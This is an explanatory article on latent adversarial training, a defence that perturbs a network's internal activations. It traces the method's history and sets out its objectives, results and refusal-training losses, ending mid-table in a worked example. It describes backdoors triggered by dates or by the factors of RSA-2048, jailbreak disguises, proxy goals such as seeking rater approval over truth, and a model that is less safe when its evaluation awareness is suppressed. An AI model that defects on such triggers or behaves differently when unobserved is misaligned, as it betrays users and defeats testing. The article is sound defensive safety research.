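# Latent adversarial training: making models safer by perturbing their internal activations

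## What latent adversarial training is and what problem it addresses

Latent adversarial training (LAT) fine-tunes a neural network to keep behaving well when an adversary disturbs its internal state. It is a variant of adversarial training, an older method in which developers alter a model's inputs until the model fails, then train it to behave well on the altered inputs. LAT instead alters the activations, the numbers the network computes between its input and its output. It aims to suppress bad behaviour even when nobody can find the input that triggers it.

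Such inputs are hard to find because there are so many possible prompts. A language model reads text as tokens (words or fragments of words), and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ different twenty-token prompts. Developers try a tiny fraction of these, using test sets, automated attacks and red-teaming, in which people or other models try to provoke a failure. A model can pass all of these tests and still fail on a prompt they didn't include.

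In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) name several kinds of failure that developers can miss. A *backdoor*, or trojan, is a behaviour that someone has planted in a model, usually by adding poisoned examples to its training data, and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be almost anything, such as a phrase, a string of symbols or a date. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. People have built jailbreaks out of persuasive prose, invented personas, languages that are rare in the training data, encoded text and pictures made of keyboard characters. Developers can also miss attacks that nobody has devised yet and anomalies too rare to turn up in testing.

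Ordinary adversarial training generally needs an example of a failure to fix it, and sometimes it fixes little more than that example. Casper and colleagues cite Ziegler and colleagues (2022), whose classifiers stayed somewhat vulnerable to the same attack method used to produce their training examples. In the 2024 Sleeper Agents experiment, adversarial training even strengthened a planted backdoor.

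Part of the problem may be fine-tuning itself, the further training that turns a general-purpose model into, say, a polite assistant. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* that fine-tuning largely suppresses unwanted abilities rather than removing them. Following Jain and colleagues, they describe fine-tuning as adding a "wrapper" around a stable set of underlying capabilities. A good deal of evidence fits this description, since abilities that a model has stopped showing can return after someone deletes some of its weights or fine-tunes it on a few examples. This is a problem for *unlearning*, training meant to remove particular knowledge or abilities from a model, because an ability that returns so easily was probably never removed.

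A model can develop a failure that nobody planted. Training rewards a model for low loss, a numerical score of how far its outputs fall from the desired ones, but the model may learn to pursue a different objective. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, drew this distinction in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). The learned objective is a *proxy goal* when it matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. For instance, a model rewarded for satisfying human raters might learn to seek their approval instead of the truth, and testing won't reveal the difference as long as the raters check carefully. Such a model could stay fully competent in a new setting while pursuing the wrong goal.

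### Inside the model

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the result on. Training adjusts the network's *weights*, which then stay fixed while the model is in use. The *activations*, also called hidden states or latents, are the intermediate results, and they change with the input.

Current language models are transformers, which keep a running vector, called the *residual stream*, for each token position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds something to it. The vector typically holds 4,096 numbers in models of seven or eight billion parameters, the size on which researchers have mostly tried LAT. LAT perturbs this vector, which by the middle of the network encodes both the word at that position and information the model has computed about the text so far.

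### The two objectives

Cut the network in two at some layer. Call everything before the cut $f$, the feature extractor, which turns an input into activations. Call everything after it $g$, which turns those activations into an output. An undisturbed model then computes $g(f(x))$. Casper and colleagues write the objective of ordinary adversarial training in this notation:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i} \max_{\delta_i^{x}} \; \mathcal{L}\big(g_{\theta_2}(f_{\theta_1}(x_i + \delta_i^{x})),\, y_i\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta_i^{x}\|_p \le \epsilon$$

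- $x_i$ is the $i$-th training input and $y_i$ is the output the developers want for it.
- $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the weights of $f$ and $g$, and $\theta$ stands for both together.
- $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which grows as the model's output departs from $y_i$.
- $\delta_i^{x}$ is the perturbation, the change that the adversary makes to input $i$.
- $\epsilon$ is the perturbation bound. The double bars measure the size of the perturbation; with $p = 2$ this is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squares.

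The inner part of the formula finds, for each example, the permitted perturbation that makes the loss as large as possible. The outer part chooses the weights that make the total of those worst-case losses as small as possible. In practice, training alternates between the two problems and solves neither exactly. In the *attack step*, the weights stay fixed while an optimiser, called the "adversary", adjusts the perturbation by following the gradient, which gives the direction in which each number must move to raise the loss. The usual procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step and shrinks the perturbation back inside the bound if it has grown too large. In the *defence step*, the perturbation stays fixed and the weights change to lower the loss.

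Here is the latent version:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i} \max_{\delta_i^{\ell}} \; \mathcal{L}\big(g_{\theta_2}(f_{\theta_1}(x_i) + \delta_i^{\ell}),\, y_i\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta_i^{\ell}\|_p \le \epsilon$$

The only difference is that the perturbation has moved from inside the brackets of $f$ to outside them, so the model first processes the input as usual and the adversary then shifts the result. The superscript $\ell$ marks a perturbation of latents. Both formulas describe untargeted attacks, which push the model away from the desired output towards anything else. Sheshadri and colleagues also use targeted attacks, which push the model towards one particular bad output.

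Perturbing activations also has a practical advantage for language models. An image is a grid of numbers, so adding a small number to each pixel gives another image. Text is made of discrete tokens, and a word like "bomb" can't be changed by a small amount to give another word. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) therefore writes the ordinary objective so that the adversary picks an altered input $x'$ from a set of permitted variants of $x$, rather than adding a perturbation to $x$. Searching that set means trying out substitutions, which is slow. Activations are continuous, so gradient methods apply to them directly. These methods can first be used at the embedding, the vector that represents each token before the first layer. Several research groups had already trained models against perturbations there, and LAT perturbs activations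 in deeper layers.

### Why a hidden layer might be the better place to attack

The main argument for latent adversarial training is a hypothesis about how networks organise information. The space of possible inputs is vast, but only a few properties of any input matter for what the model does. Over successive layers, a network builds more compressed and abstract representations of those properties. Casper and colleagues infer that a failure that is hard to trigger through the input may be easier to trigger by changing these representations.

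A jailbreak may disguise a harmful request by putting it in a rare language, a cipher or a story, and a search over inputs has to discover each disguise separately. But if all the disguises work by weakening some internal signal that the request is harmful, an adversary with access to the activations can weaken that signal directly. Training the model to refuse anyway would then protect it against disguises that nobody has thought of. If each disguise instead worked through a different internal mechanism, a handful of internal perturbations would cover few of them.

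Work on activation steering, in which researchers add a chosen vector to a model's activations while it runs, gives the hypothesis some support. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) cites two cases. Arditi and colleagues found a single direction in the residual stream that switches refusal on and off in chat models. Anthropic reported that Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses in standard tests, but became less safe when researchers used steering to suppress its awareness of being evaluated; under one steering vector, the rate of misaligned behaviour reached 8 per cent. Small internal changes can evidently bring out behaviour that ordinary prompts do not, though some other prompt might also have brought it out.

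The adversary in LAT may often create hidden states that no real input could produce. This gives it more freedom than any user has, by design. Casper and colleagues explain that the mapping from one layer to the next is typically not surjective, meaning that some states of the later layer correspond to no state of the earlier one.

That explanation needs correcting for transformers. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove that the standard building block, which rescales its input before processing it and then adds the result back to the original, can reach every state. The block computes $x + F(\mathrm{LN}(x))$, where $\mathrm{LN}$ is the rescaling. The rescaled vector has limited size, so $F(\mathrm{LN}(x))$ does too, however large $x$ is. Reaching a target $y$ requires an $x$ that satisfies $x = y - F(\mathrm{LN}(x))$, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem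 guarantees that one exists. If users could feed in arbitrary vectors, they could therefore reach any hidden state in principle.

Users, however, type text, which is discrete. With a limit on prompt length there are only finitely many prompts, so at any given layer real inputs produce only finitely many points in a continuous space. Mishra and colleagues use this to prove that, for networks with smooth activation functions, a steered state almost surely matches no prompt at all. They also searched for prompts that match steered states in three open-weight models and found none. Their theorems concern one fixed vector added at every token position, whereas a LAT adversary can choose a different vector for each position and could in principle exactly reproduce a state that some other prompt produces. But those states are isolated points, so a generic perturbation will miss them. Casper and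 colleagues' conclusion therefore still holds, but for a different reason.

A perturbed state that is close enough to a real one can produce the same words without matching it exactly. Some perturbations therefore approximate the effects of real inputs that nobody has found. Others do not resemble the effects of any input, and training against them takes effort and may make the model worse at ordinary tasks without preventing any failure that could occur. To limit this, Casper and colleagues clip the perturbed activations to the range of values in the current batch of unperturbed examples. This keeps each value within that range, but it cannot ensure that any input would produce the same combination of values.

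Casper and colleagues use latent adversarial training to make models robust to differences between development and deployment that nobody can specify beforehand, such as backdoors, jailbreaks, novel attacks and rare anomalies. They perturb activations as a training device, and explicitly reject the reading that the goal is to withstand people who edit activations. The threat model, the statement of what a defence is supposed to defend against, therefore includes a user who can only type but not someone who downloads the weights and alters the hidden states. Success should be judged by how the model handles kinds of input that it never met in training, and a model could do well on that test while remaining easy to subvert by altering its hidden states.

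### From pseudo-inputs to the Surgeon

The safety argument for this kind of training predates the experiments on language models. In 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano was asking how to guarantee that a model never behaves unacceptably, even on inputs unlike its training data. He counted deliberately deceiving one's overseers as unacceptable, but not making an honest mistake or doing nothing of interest. An obvious approach is to have an adversary search for inputs that make the model behave unacceptably, and to train the model with a penalty for that behaviour. Christiano saw a clear gap in this approach, which is that there are some inputs the adversary cannot construct.

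Christiano's example was RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. Nobody then knew the two factors, but anyone who has them can check them with one multiplication. A model could behave perfectly until it sees the factors in its input and then act against its users. The adversary may understand exactly what the model is doing and still be unable to produce the triggering input, because that would require factoring the number. If someone later publishes the factors, the model will misbehave in deployment. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), Hubinger observed that the same holds for any condition that is easier to check than to bring about. For example, a model might tell deployment from training by looking for a date later than the end of its training.

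Christiano proposed relaxing the adversary's task so that it only has to describe an input, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", rather than produce one. Such a description is called a *pseudo-input*. For the scheme to be useful, the adversary must be able to easily find a pseudo-input on which the model behaves unacceptably, if there is one, and it must be feasible for a good model to behave acceptably on all of them. These conditions are in tension, because an adversary that may propose "whatever inputs would make this model want to kill everyone" defeats any model, however safe. Hubinger tried to reduce this tension by weighting each pseudo-input by how likely it was to come up in deployment, which requires a way to estimate that likelihood. According to *low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of personal study notes, Christiano also suggested a more mechanical approach,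 which was to let the adversary alter the model's activations "in some reasonable way" and see whether catastrophe follows.

Adam Jermyn's *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022) developed that suggestion into a training procedure with an *Agent*, the model being trained, and a *Surgeon*, its adversary. The Agent processes an input, producing a hidden state and an output. The Surgeon, which has full access to the hidden state, looks for a modification that makes the Agent perform badly, such as adding 5 to a certain neuron. Training then updates the Agent's weights to improve its behaviour under that modification, which is treated as a constant. These are the attack and defence steps of the latent objective under different names.

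Jermyn's motivating example is an Agent that defects only when its input contains a valid solution to a hard cryptographic problem. The Surgeon doesn't need to solve the problem. Somewhere in the middle of the Agent, a switch must register whether a solution has appeared, and the Surgeon only has to find and flip it.

In a toy version, $f$ reduces every input to one number $h$, which is 1 if the text contains a solution and 0 if it does not, and the Agent's tendency to defect rises smoothly with $h$. On every input that anyone can write, $h$ is 0. Small edits to the text leave it at 0, so they give no direction for a search over inputs to follow. At the hidden layer, however, the gradient shows that raising $h$ raises the loss. If the perturbation bound is 1, the Surgeon can raise $h$ to 1, and training will change the weights downstream until $h = 1$ no longer leads to defection. If the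 bound is 0.2, the Surgeon can raise $h$ only to 0.2, and training may not change what the Agent does at $h = 1$.

The bound can also be too loose, and Jermyn expected this to be the more common problem. If the goal is a language model that never outputs the word "kill", a Surgeon with access to the final layer can always force the word out, and the Agent learns nothing useful from losing. Jermyn proposed keeping the Surgeon away from the last few layers, letting it change perhaps a tenth of the activations in a layer, and capping the size of each change. A reader of the post suggested limiting the total change instead, so that the Surgeon could make a few large changes or many small ones. Later work settled on a similar limit, an L2 bound on the whole perturbation with no restriction on how many activations it changes. This bound serves the purpose of Christiano's two conditions, but it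 measures only distance in activation space. Unlike Hubinger's weighting, it doesn't account for how likely any real input is to push the model that far.

Jermyn wanted the Surgeon to be simple, more like a fuzzer (a program that feeds random or malformed data to software to expose faults) than a second intelligent model. One reason was the fear that a clever Surgeon might train the Agent towards the Surgeon's own goals. Projected gradient descent is about as simple as a Surgeon could be. The post included no experiments, and Jermyn doubted that the method could fix a model that was already robustly deceptive.

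Researchers in computer vision had been perturbing hidden layers since at least 2018, mainly as an efficient defence against small changes to images. Casper and colleagues applied the technique to failures that developers have not identified, and Sheshadri and colleagues followed within months with targeted attacks on language models. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published both papers in 2025. The method remains in use, and Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, rank it among the most effective defences against adversarial attacks, but note that it can make models less useful. They experimented on open models of seven and eight billion parameters because the training needs direct access to hidden states and gradients, which companies that offer their models only through an interface do not provide.

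## Hidden-layer attacks in image and small text models

Researchers perturbed hidden layers for several years before anyone tried the technique on a chatbot. They worked mostly on image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. They wanted classifiers that make fewer mistakes on new pictures, or that withstand pixel changes too small for a person to notice. Casper and colleagues still included a classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection in their 2024 experiments. Other researchers perturbed the word embeddings of small language models, mostly to raise scores on language tests.

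The image studies use two measures. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack has altered them, so it depends on the attack's strength.

### Borrowing gradients from the previous batch

Adversarial training is expensive because every attack step needs another pass through the network. Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa (2017), in *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*, avoided most of that expense by reusing gradients that training computes anyway. A network trains on images in small batches. After each batch, an algorithm called backpropagation works out the gradient of the loss at every layer, and training normally discards these gradients once it has updated the weights. Their procedure keeps them:

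1. Run the first batch as usual. At each block of layers, store the sign of the gradient, which is +1 or −1 for each activation.
2. Run the next batch, adding the stored signs, multiplied by a small step size, to the activations of the same block.
3. Use the gradients from this perturbed run both to update the weights and to replace the stored signs.
4. Repeat the second and third steps for the remaining batches. Remove the perturbations when training ends.

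Each image receives a perturbation computed from a different image, usually of another class. To check that these perturbations do harm, the researchers applied them to a small network that had 92.4 per cent clean accuracy and no adversarial training. With a step size of 0.1, the borrowed gradients cut its accuracy to 21.7 per cent. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single gradient step on the pixels of the image itself, cut it to 41.6 per cent. The comparison is loose because the borrowed gradients act on every layer and FGSM acts only on the input. But when the researchers applied borrowed gradients to the pixels alone, accuracy barely changed. A direction that harms one image at a hidden layer evidently tends to harm others too. LAT depends on something similar, because perturbations found on training prompts have to resemble the ones that matter on new prompts.

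The main benefit was higher clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a 56-layer network improved from 91.5 to 94.1 per cent. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the same design improved from 68.2 to 71.4 per cent. An older network trained on ImageNet improved from 56.1 to 59.2 per cent.

Robustness improved as well, though less than with ordinary adversarial training. Under an FGSM attack of size 0.1 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 34.7 per cent for a normally trained network, 68.4 per cent for one trained on perturbed layers and 77.1 per cent for one trained on perturbed inputs. On clean images, the network trained on perturbed layers was more accurate than the one trained on perturbed inputs, at 91.2 per cent against 88.7 per cent. FGSM is a weak test, and some networks in later experiments withstood it but failed completely against an attack with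 more steps.

### Weak layers inside robust networks

By 2019 the standard defence for image classifiers was to train them on inputs altered by projected gradient descent. In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) examined whether this also made the hidden layers robust. They cut trained networks at various depths and attacked the activations at the cut. To set a fair limit on the perturbation, they measured how far an input attack typically moves the activations at that layer. The part of the network after the cut was easier to fool than the whole network. This weakness generally grew with depth, then lessened in the last few layers.

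A network can be robust as a whole while its second half is fragile, because the first half may shrink a perturbation before passing it on. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. For a network split into $f$ and $g$,

$$L_{g \circ f} \le L_g \, L_f .$$

If $f$ scales changes by a factor of at most 0.5 and $g$ by at most 4, the whole network scales them by at most 2. Training on altered inputs encourages the whole network to become less sensitive, but it may leave $g$ as sensitive as before. Kumari and colleagues estimated these bounds and found that adversarial training had lowered the one for the whole network but had not consistently changed those for the later parts.

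To fix this, they fine-tuned the network for one to five more passes through the training data. At each step they ran one PGD attack on the images and another on the activations of a chosen hidden layer, then updated the weights to lower a weighted sum of the two losses. They called this latent adversarial training, three years before Jermyn used the same name for the scheme with the Surgeon.

On CIFAR-10, two passes raised robust accuracy to 53.8 per cent, compared with 47.1 per cent for the same amount of fine-tuning on input attacks alone. Clean accuracy rose by half a point. Robust accuracy also improved by four to six points on CIFAR-100, a set of house-number photographs and a reduced version of ImageNet, although clean accuracy on the reduced ImageNet fell from 91.8 to 89.9 per cent. These figures slightly overstate the method's benefit because they come from the best-performing layer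 for each dataset. Choosing at random among four layers at each step still gave 53.5 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Random noise at the same hidden layer gave no improvement (47.0 per cent), and a one-step attack there gave very little (48.8 per cent). The benefit therefore came from searching over several steps for a harmful direction. LAT on language models kept that search.

The method for setting the perturbation bound was harder to reuse because it relied on measuring how far real attacks move the activations. Developers don't have real attacks to measure when they are worried about failures nobody has found.

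Kumari and colleagues also turned the method into an attack. They found a harmful perturbation at a hidden layer, then adjusted the image's pixels until it produced roughly those activations by itself. The resulting images fooled the CIFAR-10 network about as often as ordinary PGD did, with accuracy at 47.5 per cent under their attack and 47.4 per cent under PGD. For images, real inputs can therefore produce at least some harmful hidden states, and gradient-based search can find those inputs. Finding an input that produces the chosen activations is much harder with text, which fits Mishra and colleagues' failure to find prompts that reproduce steered states.

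### Keeping fast adversarial training from collapsing

Training against FGSM is several times faster than training against PGD, but it can lead to *catastrophic overfitting*, in which a network loses nearly all of its robustness within a single pass through the data while its clean accuracy stays high. FGSM takes a single gradient step, which finds a damaging perturbation only if the loss changes almost linearly around the image. After catastrophic overfitting, the loss is sharply curved, so FGSM's one large step misses damaging perturbations that PGD's several smaller steps would find.

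Park and Lee (2021), in *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, prevented the collapse by perturbing hidden layers as well as the input. Backpropagation computes the gradients at the hidden layers on its way back to the pixels, so they cost nothing extra. The method, which they named SLAT, takes one step at each chosen layer $k$:

$$\delta_k = \eta_k \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{h_k}\mathcal{L}\big)$$

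Here $h_k$ is the vector of activations at layer $k$ and $\eta_k$ is the step size. The network then processes the image again with all the perturbations in place, and training lowers the resulting loss. To first order, a perturbation changes the loss by its product with the gradient. Multiplying each number in the gradient by its own sign gives its absolute value, so the loss rises by about

$$\sum_k \eta_k \,\big\|\nabla_{h_k}\mathcal{L}\big\|_1 ,$$

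where the double bars with subscript 1 denote the sum of absolute values. Training against these perturbations therefore acts as a penalty on large gradients. It flattens the loss around each image, which keeps the single-step approximation accurate.

Park and Lee compared the methods on CIFAR-10, allowing attacks to change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. They tested each network with a 50-step PGD attack and AutoAttack, a set of attacks, one of which doesn't use gradients.

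| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, seven steps | 84.9 | 51.6 | 48.7 | 383 |
| FGSM | 87.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 101 |
| FGSM with a direct penalty on curvature | 82.9 | 48.9 | 46.2 | 298 |
| SLAT | 85.9 | 47.1 | 44.6 | 105 |

SLAT recovered most of the robustness of PGD training in little more than a quarter of the time, but only when it perturbed the right layers. The version in the table perturbs the input and two early blocks of the network. When Park and Lee perturbed the input and two later blocks instead, robust accuracy fell to zero. Perturbing all four blocks restored it, but clean accuracy dropped to 81.4 per cent.

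Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa had found the opposite pattern for clean accuracy, which rose most once they included the deeper layers. Kumari and colleagues got their best CIFAR-10 result from a fairly deep layer, and layers deeper than that gave worse results. The three groups used different networks and had different aims, so their results don't establish a general rule about depth. Researchers have also had to choose layers by experiment in language models.

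### Word embeddings in text models

A slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but replacing one word in a sentence can change its meaning and so the right answer. Checking that a substitution is harmless takes human judgement. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) avoided this by perturbing word embeddings instead of words. It studied whether adversarial training improves language models' performance on ordinary tasks, not their security. In computer vision, adversarial training usually makes models worse, by up to 10 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 15 per cent on ImageNet according to results the paper cites, but earlier experiments on text had found an improvement.

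PGD training runs the model several times to construct a perturbation, then updates the weights using only the final perturbation. Each of those runs can also produce a gradient for the weights with almost no extra computation. FreeLB averages these gradients and makes one update, so the model also learns from every intermediate perturbation.

Fine-tuning often uses dropout, which switches off a random selection of activations on each run, so successive attack steps target slightly different networks. Keeping the same selection throughout an attack raised the score on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, from 69.3 to 71.1.

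On GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, FreeLB raised the overall score of BERT-base (110 million parameters) from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of the larger RoBERTa from 88.5 to 88.8. Zhu and colleagues describe FreeLB's adversary as strictly stronger than one that edits text, because it can reach embeddings that correspond to no word. It is strictly stronger only if the perturbation bound is large enough to also reach the embeddings of substitute words, and they kept the bound small to preserve the sentence's meaning.

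Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, changed what the adversary tries to do. Their perturbation makes the model's prediction differ as much as possible from its own prediction on the unaltered sentence:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(F_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} d\big(F_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, F_\theta(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

$F_\theta$ is the whole model, $x_i$ is the embedded sentence and $d$ measures how far apart two predictions are. The first term trains the model to answer correctly on ordinary text, and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, trains it to make predictions that change little when $x_i$ is perturbed slightly. SMART also penalises large changes in the model's predictions from one update to the next.

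On RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, SMART raised BERT-base's accuracy from 63.5 to 71.2 per cent. With the limit on updates but no adversarial term, the model still reached 70.8 per cent. The adversarial term made more difference on MNLI, a much larger test of the same kind, where the full method scored 85.6 per cent, against 84.8 without that term and 84.5 for ordinary fine-tuning. SMART also raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 53.7 to 57.1 per cent on sentence pairs that people had written to fool earlier models.

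*Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from unlabelled text. BERT learns by filling in masked words, and several words may fit a gap equally well. The adversarial term in their method, ALUM, therefore compares the model's perturbed prediction with its unperturbed one instead of treating the original word as the only right answer. ALUM used ordinary training for the first 500,000 steps and added the adversarial term for the next 500,000. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, it scored 90.8, against 88.5 for standard BERT. Adversarial steps take about one and a half times as long, so Liu and colleagues also gave standard BERT extra steps to match the training time. It then reached 89.6, which left about half of ALUM's improvement.

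Researchers later trained chatbots against embedding perturbations too, aiming to make their refusals harder to break. LAT has not reliably brought the same improvement in ordinary performance, and Merzouk and colleagues warn that it can make models less useful. The size of the perturbations may explain the difference. SMART and ALUM let each number in an embedding change by at most 0.00001, far too little to turn one word into another. A LAT adversary needs perturbations large enough to bring out behaviour that the model doesn't normally show.

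### Removing backdoors from image classifiers

Recent work on image classifiers comes closer to the purpose of LAT. A backdoored classifier typically assigns any picture containing the trigger, such as a small image of a sunflower, to one class the attacker chose. The defender has the weights and some clean images but doesn't know the trigger. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) estimates how the trigger changes the hidden state without finding the trigger.

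They work at the last hidden layer, where a linear map turns the activations into a score for each class. Adding a trigger to an image shifts these activations. Iwahana and colleagues reason that the shift should be small, since attackers make triggers inconspicuous, yet large enough to send almost any image to the chosen class. For every class $k$ they therefore compute the smallest single shift $s_k$ that would send all the clean images there:

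$$\min_{s_k} \tfrac{1}{2}\|s_k\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (w_k - w_j)^\top(\hat{x}_i + s_k) \ge 0 \;\text{ for every image } i \text{ and every class } j \ne k$$

The vector $\hat{x}_i$ holds the activations for image $i$, and $w_j$ holds the weights that produce the score for class $j$. The condition requires class $k$ to score at least as high as every rival class. For each rival, only the image that is hardest to move matters, so on CIFAR-10 the 22,500 conditions (2,500 images times nine rivals) reduce to nine. A standard solver can then find the exact minimum, which PGD would only approximate.

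Planting a backdoor pulls the boundary of the target class towards the clean images, so the shift into that class should be unusually short. Iwahana and colleagues measure how many standard deviations each shift's length is from the average and flag any class that falls below a threshold. Across six kinds of attack on CIFAR-10, the backdoored class scored between −2.35 and −2.92, close to the minimum of −3 possible with ten classes. No other class in those models scored below −0.55. They then fine-tune the model to classify each clean image correctly both with and without the suspect shift added to its activations.

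| Dataset | Attack success before (%) | Attack success after (%) | Clean accuracy before (%) | Clean accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.7 | 2.4 | 93.7 | 92.2 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 99.0 | 2.4 | 94.2 | 93.9 |
| TinyImageNet | 99.8 | 0.4 | 62.2 | 58.9 |

These figures are averages over the six attacks, and one backdoor on CIFAR-10 still worked 10.9 per cent of the time. On a score that combines backdoor removal with clean accuracy, the method beat all eight rival defences on TinyImageNet and came slightly behind one rival on each of the other datasets.

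Training against the shift worked better than deleting the neurons it affects most. After deletion, attacks on CIFAR-10 still succeeded 46 per cent of the time on average, and when the researchers fine-tuned one pruned model to recover its accuracy, the backdoor returned in full.

Identifying the backdoored class mattered mainly for accuracy. When Iwahana and colleagues skipped that step and trained against the shift for a randomly chosen class each time, average attack success still fell below 5 per cent on every dataset. But clean accuracy on TinyImageNet dropped to 53.8 per cent, compared with 58.9 per cent when they identified the class. A defender who doesn't know which class the attacker is targeting can evidently still remove most backdoors by training against many possible classes, but the model loses more of its ordinary performance.

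The method assumes a single backdoored class and needs enough clean data. With only 1 per cent of the training set, accuracy on traffic signs fell to 70.2 per cent. Iwahana and colleagues also chose the weight on the shifted images based on attack success on each dataset, which a defender could not measure without the trigger.

Going through the classes one by one does not work for a chatbot, because its harmful outputs are sequences of tokens that no short list can cover. Iwahana and colleagues prove that a suitable shift exists if the weight differences $w_k - w_j$ are linearly independent, which requires at least as many activations as rival classes. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 4,096 activations at each position cannot meet that condition, so the proof does not guarantee a shift even for a single token. LAT on language models therefore relies on gradient search,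 in both untargeted and targeted attacks.

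## Choosing what the adversary aims for: untargeted and targeted attacks

Gradient search needs a score to improve, so a practitioner first has to decide what counts as success for the adversary. An *untargeted* adversary only makes the desired answer $y$ less likely, while a *targeted* one makes a particular bad answer $\tilde{y}$ more likely:

$$\text{untargeted: } \max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, y\big) \qquad\quad \text{targeted: } \min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, \tilde{y}\big)$$

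The defence step trains the model to give $y$ in both cases.

An untargeted adversary needs only examples of good behaviour. Casper and colleagues used 10,000 examples, all desirable, for the LAT stage of training a chat model. A targeted adversary also needs a bad answer to each prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues generated their data with three language models. Mistral-7B wrote harmful requests, Zephyr-7B-Beta answered them, and Llama-2-7B-chat wrote refusals. The researchers kept the requests varied by grouping them by similarity and taking one from each group.

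### The losses for refusal training

Refusal training fine-tunes a chat model to decline harmful requests. Each example consists of a harmful prompt $x$, a refusal $c$ (the chosen answer) and a harmful completion $r$ (the rejected one). Write $P_\theta(r \mid x, \delta)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ answers $x$ with $r$ while the perturbation $\delta$ is in place. The attack step looks for the perturbation that minimises

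$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\log P_\theta(r \mid x, \delta) \;-\; \log\big(1 - P_\theta(c \mid x, \delta)\big)$$

The first term falls as the harmful completion becomes more likely, and the second falls as the refusal becomes less likely. The second term alone would give an untargeted adversary. In the defence step, the two answers swap places:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{defence}} = -\log P_\theta(c \mid x, \delta) \;-\; \log\big(1 - P_\theta(r \mid x, \delta)\big)$$

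Training now updates the weights to make the refusal more likely and the harmful completion less likely. The perturbation acts only on the prompt's tokens, because the prompt is the only text the two completions share.

A model could make the defence loss small by refusing every request. Training therefore adds a benign loss, which it computes on ordinary requests with no perturbation present. This loss has two forms:

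$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}}^{\text{SFT}} = -\log P_\theta(y \mid x) \qquad\quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}}^{\text{KL}} = \mathrm{KL}\big[P_{\theta^*}(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

The supervised form (SFT, for supervised fine-tuning) trains the model to reproduce a helpful answer $y$ from a dataset. The other form uses the KL divergence to compare the model with $\theta^*$, a frozen copy from before the training. The KL divergence is zero when the two give every continuation the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities become more different. Sheshadri and colleagues used the supervised form for Llama-2 and the KL form for Llama-3, and generally got better results with KL. They suspect the KL form helps most when the dataset's answers are worse than the model's own, since the supervised form would train the model to copy those worse answers.

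The weight update lowers the sum $\mathcal{L}_{\text{defence}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}}$.

### A worked example

Suppose a model receives one harmful request, and each possible answer counts as a single unit. (A real completion has many tokens, and its log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities.) The probabilities in this example are invented. The benign loss comes from a separate question about cooking. The original model starts its reply to that question with "Bring" 60 per cent of the time, "Place" 30 per cent and something else 10 per cent. After the update, these figures are 50, 30 and 20 per cent.

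| Stage | Refusal | Harmful answer | Attack loss | Defence loss | Benign loss (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.90 | 0.02 | −ln 0.02 − ln 0.10 = 6.21 | −ln 0.90 − ln 0.98 = 0.13 | 0 |
| Under the attack | 0.10 | 0.70 | −ln 0.70 − ln 0.90 = 0.46 | −ln 0.10 − ln 0.30 = 3.51 | 0 |
| After the weight update, same perturbation | 0.60 | 0.15 | −ln 0.15 − ln 0.40 = 2.81 | −ln 0.60 − ln 0.85 = 0.67 | 0.04 |

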